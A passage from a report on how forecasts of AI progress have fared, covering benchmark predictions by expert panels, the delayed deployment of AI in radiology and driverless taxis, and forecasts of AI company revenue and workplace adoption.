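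The FrontierMath forecast covers the three original tiers of problems, which range from olympiad level to work for a specialist mathematician. The best score was 19% when the institute wrote the question. For the end of 2030, the experts' median forecast was 75% and the public's was 50%. Fewer than a quarter of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. According to Todd, AI reached 94% by September 2026. Todd was on the panel and was more optimistic than most of it, but had forecast only 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The official result could differ slightly, because the institute's rules call for the problems as they stood in April 2025, and Epoch AI may have changed some since.

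The speed could be foreseen, at least by people looking only a year ahead. The 421 people in Epoch AI's analysis had a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes one entrant in the same exercise whose forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI revenue. LEAP's panelists had the harder task of forecasting five years ahead, but they erred notably far in one direction.

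#### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro is a regularly updated set of competitive programming problems, and LEAP used only the hard ones. Published accounts of the result conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. Todd says AI reached 53% by the end of 2025 but does not name the model or the problem set.

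The 33% is better documented, but it rests on only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a reader's comment on the institute's article. Todd's 53% matches a score of eight out of 15. Judging only from that arithmetic, it could come from a stronger model or setting on the same problems, or from another quarter's set of similar size. On either figure, AI had already matched or beaten the experts' median for 2030.

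With 15 problems, each one is worth almost seven points, and chance matters a lot. If GPT-5.2 had a fixed probability of solving each problem, a result of five out of 15 would be compatible with a probability anywhere from about 15% to 58%. According to the same comment, the best four models had each solved one problem when the survey began, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. Going from three to five is a smaller step than going from one to five. Counted in problems, the experts expected the best model to go from one to about two in 2026 and to five by 2030. Their forecasts were still much too slow, but by three or four problems.

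#### METR's time horizon

The forecast of METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes four times out of five, came closest to the result. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eighteen days later, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes. That was most of the way to the experts' median for the end of the year and above the public's forecast of three hours. Todd had forecast six hours.

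The institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' date is odd given the forecast for 2026. Rising from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 means one doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate. Rising from 3.4 hours to eight takes only another 1.2 doublings, so if that happens in 2030, each doubling must take between two and a half and just over three years. The two medians therefore imply that progress will continue at its usual rate until the end of 2026 and then become at least four times slower.

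The LiveCodeBench forecasts follow a similar pattern. The score doubles within about a year, then takes four years to slightly more than double again. Some panelists may have had a good reason to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. Others may have chosen eight hours because it sounded about right for the end of the decade. Medians from separate questions can also be inconsistent even if each panelist's forecasts are consistent, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

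GPT-6 Astra may already have passed the eight-hour mark. Its 50% horizon is about a working week, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, Astra's 80% horizon is about seven to ten hours. This is only an estimate, because METR changed its tasks before it produced the figure for Astra.

### Famous problems in mathematics

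In another survey in 2025, panelists estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics, and mathematicians have solved one so far. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%.

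The AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 were more pessimistic, though LEAP's question was easier to satisfy because it counted substantial help from AI. Todd reports that the researchers' median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. That is 12 years after their date for HLMI, when machines would do every task better than people. The two dates are hard to reconcile, but they don't strictly contradict each other. People have needed a quarter of a century to solve one problem out of seven, and a machine that was better than all of us at mathematics could still need years.

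In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The equations describe how fluids move, and the prize is for proving whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can break down. Todd wrote in late October that AI "seems to have solved" the problem, but that nobody had formally validated the result and that validation could take several years. If the proof has a fatal gap, neither forecast has failed yet. If it holds, AI solved the problem 14 years before the date at which LEAP's median expert gave that a 60% chance, and about 28 years before the AI Impacts date.

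Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. He had assumed a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such a result, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd notes that the case for rapid progress in mathematics doesn't depend on Navier–Stokes alone, because by October OpenAI was claiming to have solved hundreds of other open problems. Those solutions will also take time to check, but AI has made unexpected progress unless all of them are wrong.

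### Why a doubling is easy to miss

Todd gives several reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread low scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score multiplies by the same factor in each period, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who thinks of the first rise as two points will expect the next model to raise a score of 10% to only 12%.

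The effect builds up quickly. If two scores start at 2%, and one doubles every six months while the other gains two points, both reach 4% after six months. After two years, the first is at 32% and the second is at 10%.

FrontierMath scores give a rough test of how much this explains. The best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to about 40% at the end of that year, eight and a half months later. The table shows what three simple rules, each fitted to that period, would have predicted for mid-September 2026, after another eight and a half months. The middle rule uses odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, because a score cannot keep doubling past 100%.

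| Rule | Change from April to December 2025 | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number of points | Plus 21 points | 61% |
| Multiply the odds by the same factor | Times 2.8 | 65% |
| Multiply the score by the same factor | Times 2.1 | 84% |
| Actual result | | 94% |

Todd's rule comes closest, and the 23-point gap between 61% and 84% shows how large an error thinking in percentage points can cause. But the rule could not have worked for much longer, because another doubling would have taken the score well over 100%. Odds are usually a better guide once a score is near the middle of its range, and measured in odds, FrontierMath scores rose much faster in 2026 than in 2025. Misreading the scale therefore explains only part of the error. The rest seems to come from a real acceleration in AI's progress in mathematics, which Todd also says he gave too little weight.

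### What the errors imply for 2050

The panel underestimated AI on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and perhaps the Millennium problems. In a September 2025 paper, the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI on three older benchmarks, MATH (competition problems), MMLU and QuaLITY (reading long texts). If the errors were random, some forecasts should have been too high. Consistent underestimates suggest that the panel has the wrong idea of how fast AI improves, and panelists presumably used the same idea to choose a date for AGI.

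The forecasts for METR's time horizon make this argument more specific. Experts who expect progress to become several times slower after 2026 will naturally put AGI decades away. Someone who sees no reason for such a slowdown should give an earlier date, even if she agrees with them on what AGI requires.

Estimating how much earlier is much harder. One crude method is to assume that the panel overestimates every wait by the same factor. In the summer of 2025, the median expert thought a score of 75% on FrontierMath was about five and a half years away. It took at most about 14 months, less than a quarter of that time. Shrinking the 24-year wait for AGI by the same factor would move the date from 2050 to about 2031. A factor of two would move it to 2038 instead. The range is wide because nothing connects the error on a mathematics test to the error on AGI, and a different benchmark would give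 a different factor.

There are also good reasons to think the connection is weak. AI has improved fastest at work that a program can check, such as FrontierMath problems. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to beat very good professionals in *every* office occupation, so its date depends on the tasks at which AI improves most slowly. An expert could have raised her FrontierMath forecast for 2030 from 75% to 100% without changing her view of when AI will manage a hospital or win over a difficult client. In 2025, panelists named poor long-term memory, weak continual learning and false statements as limitations of current AI, and FrontierMath measures none of these.

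The panel has also been right about some slower-moving outcomes. Todd says that most forecasters, including him, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. GDP and employment are closer than benchmark scores to what AGI would change, although they reflect AI's adoption as well as its ability.

The experts gave their AGI date in the spring of 2026, months after scores on FrontierMath passed 40% and GPT-5.2 matched their 2030 forecast for programming. If they had already taken those results into account, correcting the date for the errors in their benchmark forecasts would count those errors twice.

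LEAP panelists' ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose only slightly between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. They used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 a "technology of the millennium". Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of individual forecasts moved by no more than one point. Yet AI far exceeded several of the panel's expectations in those nine months. Either panelists had decided that benchmarks are a poor guide to impact, or they were slow to absorb the news. The ratings don't show which, and they measure impact rather than ability.

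The superforecasters' behaviour is a small hint in favour of slow absorption. In the first surveys they expected slightly less progress than the experts did. By the spring of 2026 they had raised their ratings about twice as much as the experts had, and they gave earlier dates for both AGI and the eight-hour horizon. So the forecasters who are good at changing their minds had moved further towards short timelines, though their AGI date of 2047 is still far outside the five-year window. However, they have no clear record of being more accurate than experts on this subject. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups' 2022 forecasts on 38 questions and found them about equally accurate overall.

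The panel's date is probably too late, mainly because its forecasts of task length include a slowdown that has not begun. But the benchmark errors don't justify any particular earlier date. They are as consistent with a date in the 2030s as with one before 2031.

The institute could narrow this down by checking whether the panelists who forecast benchmarks most accurately give earlier dates for AGI. It has said it wants to find out what its most accurate forecasters believe about other subjects. Epoch AI found no significant difference of this kind among its 421 participants, but they had forecast only one year ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* leaves open how accuracy over short periods relates to accuracy over five to eight years. The institute's researchers expect to find out when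 their questions for 2030 resolve.

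## How earlier forecasts of narrow AI turned out

It may take decades to learn whether LEAP's forecast date for AGI was right, but the outcomes of some older forecasts of narrow AI are already known. Two of the best known were that AI would soon do the work of radiologists and of drivers, but widespread use came much later than predicted, if at all. By contrast, forecasters in 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise.

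### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who has since won a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", referring to the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts the forecast as missed because the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

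That verdict is about jobs, but Hinton's literal prediction was about ability, and it did better. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model, CheXNet, that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, according to El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*. Some of these read particular kinds of image at least as well as a trained radiologist. But most radiology models look for a single finding in one type of scan, so Hinton was right about some narrow tasks and wrong about reading scans in general.

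Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Mousa puts radiologists' average income that year at $520,000, up 48% since 2015, while Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, puts it at $571,000, presumably from a different survey. Demand was still high in 2026, when El Espectador reported that the profession should grow by at least 26% over the next three decades. In November, Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, described a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners but do not interpret the images, so their shortage suggests demand for scans more than for radiologists.

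### Why hospitals still employ radiologists

Hinton now calls his prediction "way early". In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), he explained that cheaper and faster reading had led hospitals to do more scans. He also said he had based his idea of the job on a former student, a radiologist who "never talked to people" and spent all his time interpreting images.

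Most hospital radiologists have a more varied job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the interpreting instantly and the other work per scan stayed the same, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many scans (1/0.64). A hospital with a fixed number of scans could then manage with 36% fewer radiologists, but a 56% rise in scanning would keep all of them busy.

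Scanning has grown that much before. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American patient rose by 60% as hospitals replaced film with digital images. Digital systems had greatly increased radiologists' productivity, yet Mousa reports no layoffs. Demand is less certain to grow as much again. A reader of her article also objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, as Hinton's student did, so AI could replace much more of their work.

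AI also does worse in hospitals than on benchmarks. People who assemble training data usually leave out blurred images and doubtful diagnoses, the cases where doctors most need help. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply its training data, because the scanners and patients differ. One radiologist described a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding. Each kind of mistake may be rare, but a busy hospital sees unusual cases every day.

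Putting a doctor in charge does not necessarily solve this problem. In the 1990s, trials found that early software for spotting breast cancer made radiologists more accurate, and by 2010 American clinics used such software on about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of community clinics, those using the software performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same images without prompts found 68%. The first group seem to have assumed that an image without a prompt was clear.

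The FDA demands much more of a system that works without a doctor. The maker must show that the system will reject any image it cannot read reliably. IDx-DR, one of the few to qualify, checks for eye disease caused by diabetes. It can be used only on adults not already diagnosed with that disease, and it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. A company that retrains its model needs approval again. Malpractice policies now often exclude any diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, because one software fault could injure patients in many hospitals.

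Some hospital managers think these rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI today. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* replies that this would transfer the risk to patients. If Katz is right, a change in the law could quickly end much of the delay. But the rules exist partly because models fail on unfamiliar images, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from regulation and how much from unreliable AI.

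### Driverless cars

Car companies gave more specific dates than Hinton did. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. In 2017 General Motors said it would launch a large robotaxi service in 2019, and in April 2019 Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. None of these happened on time.

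General Motors eventually opened a service in San Francisco through its subsidiary Cruise. According to Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Cruise was not fully open about its safety problems, including an accident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later.

The most successful company has been Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009. It started offering the public driverless rides in 2020, according to Silicon UK's *Waymo Doubles Weekly Paid Robotaxi Trips Since May*, but gave only hundreds a week. Anyone who forecast driverless taxis by 2020 was therefore right that they would exist, but wrong by at least six years if they expected them to be common.

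| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" |

In this table, Waymo's rides grew fivefold in the 11 months to April 2025 and doubled in the next 11, but the company's public figure has hardly changed since. Actual growth has probably continued, and FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026* estimates 550,000 to 700,000 rides a week. In California, where companies must report their data, Waymo provided a record 1.53 million rides in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

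UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo operated in 15 markets by December. Its November recall filings covered 4,488 vehicles, less than 0.5% of the million that Musk had promised from Tesla. Even recent company forecasts look too optimistic. In February 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana expected a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to Sherwood News' *Waymos now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. FutureSearch thinks that is very unlikely.

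The goal for self-driving cars has also become more modest. Brooks, a robotics researcher, recalls that the term originally meant a car that a family could own and send anywhere, with nobody driving it from inside or remotely. It now usually means a taxi that works in certain areas and can get help from a person.

#### Rare situations on the road

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed why the cars still need people. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote worker a request for confirmation. Its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked junctions across the city. A company with enough staff for the usual number of odd situations can still have far too few when one event affects hundreds of cars.

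Roadworks have caused more lasting trouble. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and that the company suspended freeway rides everywhere else as well. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The state was concerned that such incidents kept recurring, after similar ones in May.

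A human driver who misreads a line of traffic cones endangers one car, but Waymo's cars share their software, so the same mistake could happen wherever they meet the same cones. A regulator may therefore stop an entire service after a few incidents. Malpractice insurers similarly worry that radiology software could repeat a mistake. One correction can also improve every car, but the company has to prove that the correction works before the state will lift a ban.

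### How errors add up

Long jobs make reliability harder to achieve. Suppose an AI agent has to complete *n* steps in a row, each with probability *p* of success, and one failure ruins the job. If the failures are independent, the chance of finishing is

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

A 20-step job with a 99% chance of success at each step succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). With a 95% chance at each step, it succeeds only 36% of the time.

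| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

To finish the 20-step job 99% of the time, the agent could fail on only about one step in 2,000.

The calculation underestimates the agent's success rate if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it repairs half of them, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and it finishes the 20-step job 90% of the time. The calculation is also wrong if a few unusual cases cause most of the failures.

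Waymo's data give a rough example. Hubbard reports that remote staff helped its Californian cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, so a car had about a 99.5% chance of driving any one mile without help. That chance falls to about 98% over an average passenger trip of 4.25 miles, and to 61% over 100 miles. These stops mostly add cost and delay, and are not accidents. They help explain why short city taxi rides became practical before a car that could take a family across the country on its own.

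The formula also helps explain why AI can do very well on a test and still be of limited use. Most tests score each question separately, so a rise from 95% to 99% looks small. In a 100-step job, the same rise means that AI goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding more than a third of the time. Another small rise, to 99.9%, would make it reliable enough for some purposes. A long delay in deployment could therefore end fairly suddenly, although the law and the rest of the job might still slow deployment.

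### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Test scores don't depend on overcoming these practical obstacles, and forecasters have tended to underestimate them. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June for the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared their first forecasts with the results.

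| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising pictures altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were far outside the ranges the forecasters had considered likely. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected the best score to pass 50% by 2025, but it passed 50% three years earlier than that.

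Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made some forecasters look more certain than they were. However, Steinhardt also paid the Samotsvety group for a MATH forecast without this limit, and the 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

The size of the MATH error depended heavily on luck. Google published the 50.3% result, up from a previous record of about 7%, on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. Progress on a single benchmark can come in large jumps, so one comparison on one date is a poor measure of a forecaster's skill. But the MMLU result makes bad luck a less convincing explanation for the whole contest.

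Forecasters did better the following year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score reached 69.6% in June 2023, a little below the middle of Steinhardt's prediction. He somewhat underestimated MMLU, though the result was well within his range. The Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, but their MMLU estimate was again much too low, even though Steinhardt had publicly warned that it looked too low.

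### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the AI forecasts with the institute, participants worked in teams over four months and had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade one another. They made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

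One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, when Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the AI experts had given it 8.6%. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the chances both groups gave to this and three other results.

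| What happened | Superforecasters' chance | AI experts' chance |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Even a good forecaster will sometimes give a 2.3% chance to something that happens, but the superforecasters gave low chances to all four results. These misses were not independent, because the same improvements in language models led to all four results. Still, the participants had plenty of warning. At least one of them cited Steinhardt's first results as a reason not to underestimate progress, but the groups' forecasts for MATH were still too low.

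Some people did take the possibility of a gold medal seriously. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet the researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win one by 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger counts his forecast as correct.

The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the AI experts gave it 9%. The AI experts also gave the higher probability on the Olympiad question, but only five of them answered the question about AGI.

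### A pattern from a few cases

In these cases, AI reached high test scores sooner than forecasters expected but came into widespread use later than they expected. LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath and competitive programming also predicted slower progress than occurred. But there are only two deployment cases, and journalists still write about them largely because the predictions failed publicly. A correct forecast that some office task would be automated would attract much less attention.

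AI has spread quickly in some kinds of work, such as content moderation. Mousa notes that machines make 94% of the decisions about removing content on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. No law requires a licensed professional to approve these decisions, and mistakes are usually easy to reverse. The delays in radiology and driving are therefore mainly evidence about jobs where mistakes can injure people.

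The test results have their own selection problem, because researchers like to ask about benchmarks on which AI is still doing badly, where the answers are more interesting. When the best score is 7%, a forecast of 12.7% can be too high by only a few points, unless scores fall, but it can be too low by more than 80. Large errors are therefore more likely to be underestimates of progress. The one benchmark in Steinhardt's contest where AI fell short of the forecast measured robustness to misleading images, which is more relevant to using AI in hospitals or cars than another exam score would be.

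Different people also made the two kinds of forecast. Heads of companies with cars to sell predicted deployment, while paid forecasters with no product to sell predicted most of the scores. General optimism among the company heads may explain part of the difference, but two pieces of evidence count against it explaining all of it. In 2018, Brooks made technology forecasts, including some for driverless cars. Many readers thought they were very pessimistic, but he now thinks they were slightly too optimistic overall. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores overestimated how fast climate technology would spread. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the climate experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

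More recent forecasts of test scores have underestimated progress less consistently. Steinhardt and Metaculus did well in 2023, as did Epoch AI's 421 respondents on FrontierMath in 2025, though all of them were forecasting only about a year ahead and could learn from the earlier surprises.

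## Forecasts of generative AI revenue, adoption and productivity

Generative AI has faced fewer legal obstacles than radiology software or driverless cars because people don't need a medical licence or a freeway permit to use a chatbot. Forecasters have mostly underestimated its makers' revenue. Their forecasts of its use at work were more accurate, and its effects on the wider economy are still hard to detect.

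A revenue forecast usually starts from the *run rate*, or annualised revenue, which is a company's recent income scaled up to a full year. A company that earns $2 billion in one month has a run rate of $24 billion. The forecaster then chooses a growth rate and extends the curve, typically for one to five years:

R(t) = R₀ × gᵗ

R₀ is the current run rate, g is the factor by which it grows each year, and t is the number of years.

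Epoch AI used this method to predict when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. Since each company's annualized revenue passed $1 billion, Anthropic's had grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, which put the crossover in mid-2026. Epoch AI called the method aggressive, because growth that fast often slows, and Anthropic's had already slowed to about sevenfold a year. But the forecast was right. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, while OpenAI's was just over $40 billion in August.

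The formula has no term for what AI can do. The forecaster assumes AI will remain a product that people buy and supervise, and that sales will therefore depend on the number of customers and how much each pays.

### Revenue

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds the two companies' run rates together, so that a customer who switches from one to the other doesn't count as growth. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

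Superforecasters had expected about $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Epoch AI's count reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd. Todd himself forecast $225 billion in "frontier revenue", which may include other companies. The table compares these forecasts with the latest figures, $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November and $81 billion for Anthropic in a filing reported earlier that month.

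| Forecast or result | Combined run rate, end of 2026 | Growth from $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $90 billion | 3-fold |
| Growth of 2025 repeated | Over $120 billion | Over 4-fold |
| Todd | $225 billion | 7.5-fold |
| Latest figures (November) | About $131 billion | 4.4-fold |

The superforecasters in effect expected 2026 to resemble 2024. Repeating the growth of 2025 would have given a better forecast than either theirs or Todd's.

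Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. Most other measures were behind the scenario at the time, so revenue can exceed a forecast even when the abilities that are supposed to produce it fall short. The companies also underestimated their own revenue. In a projection that The Information called optimistic, they expected a combined $85 billion by 2027. They took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of $108 billion a year.

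Growth has slowed since the summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about 47% in the third quarter, after rising by more than 140% in the second. OpenAI's run rate hardly changed in October and November, partly because its GPT-6.2 model did not impress customers, and ended nearly 20% below the company's outlook (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026)). The combined run rate has grown by about a quarter since late August. At that pace, it would grow two- to threefold in a year, compared with more than sixfold at the pace of the first eight months.

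Short-term forecasts of a slowdown can also be wrong. Investors had cut their year-end forecasts for Anthropic to about $74 billion, according to *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026). Soon afterwards, the company reported a revenue run rate of $81 billion in its filing, but warned that growth might slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

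#### Uncertain counts

The run rates are uncertain. At the end of September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, but Hindustan Times' report implies about $50 billion on the same date. The lower figure fits better with OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $10 billion. OpenAI's measure adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so one busy month can raise it a good deal. In July, Axios (2026) reported another data company's estimate of about $120 billion for the combined rate, when Epoch AI's estimate was about $100 billion, so a forecast of $110 billion for that month would have been too low or too high depending on the estimate used.

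#### Two sources of growth

You and Bye distinguish growth that comes from better models from growth that comes from more people adopting existing ones. They suggest that coding agents became good enough to be widely useful in late 2025, and that this drove much of the surge in 2026, just as ChatGPT drove much of the surge in 2023. Each surge follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then flattening as the likely customers sign up. Revenue keeps growing quickly only if new abilities, such as managing large projects or doing office work outside programming, start new curves before the old ones flatten.

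The slowdown since August could mean that coding agents are nearing the top of their growth curve. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI had cut its prices aggressively, so the slowdown could also come from a price war and one disappointing model. A few months of data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Use at work

In 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the public's median prediction was 10%. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts gave a 75% chance that the share would reach at least 9%.

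The early results suggest that forecasters again underestimated how much generative AI would be used, but overestimated how fast its use would grow. Todd says that most expected a share of 4% by the end of 2025, when the actual share was 5.7%. But the institute had shown its panelists a starting figure of 2%, taken from an early version of a survey, so a forecast of 4% meant that use would double. The revised version put the share in November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%. Measured from the midpoint of 4.1%, use rose by about 40%.

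Even the 40% growth rate is doubtful, because 5.7% lies within the previous year's range. To reach 18% by the end of 2030, the share would have to grow by about 26% a year, which is slower than the recent pace if the midpoint of that range is right. On this evidence, LEAP's forecast looks reasonable or slightly low.

The survey behind these numbers, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, shows why how many people use generative AI and how much they use it need separate forecasts. In late 2024, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, but only 27% of employed people had used it for work in the previous week, and 10% used it every working day. Respondents reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all work hours.

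A rough calculation connects LEAP's forecast to productivity. If AI assisted 4.1% of work hours and saved 1.4%, it saved about a third of an hour per hour of use. At the same ratio, assisting 18% of hours would save about 6%. If workers spent all the saved time on equally useful work, the productivity gain over six years would be just under five percentage points, or 0.8 points a year. Economists would notice that increase, but it would not be an economic revolution. The ratio could be quite wrong, because the 4.1% is so uncertain and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

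Hours of use don't show whether a company gains anything from AI. In 2025 the consultancy Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. The Straits Times credits agents with part of OpenAI's recovery in 2026, but this is not evidence against Gartner's forecast, because companies can spend more on agents overall while cancelling failed projects. Testing the forecast directly would require counting the projects started and cancelled, and comparing them with ordinary software projects, which companies also often abandon. Gartner also sells advice to companies choosing technology, and warnings about failed projects help publicize that advice.

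### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most influential case that AI's economic effects will lag far behind its abilities. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under their control, and that it will spread as earlier tools did. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

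They separate invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model, and innovation turns the method into a product, such as a program that reviews contracts. Adoption happens when a law firm decides to use the program. Diffusion is the slower change across the profession, as firms alter how they train junior lawyers, check work and charge for it. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in the method need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

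#### The electric factory

Their main precedent is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a central shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the shaft, regardless of their place in the production process. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved little.

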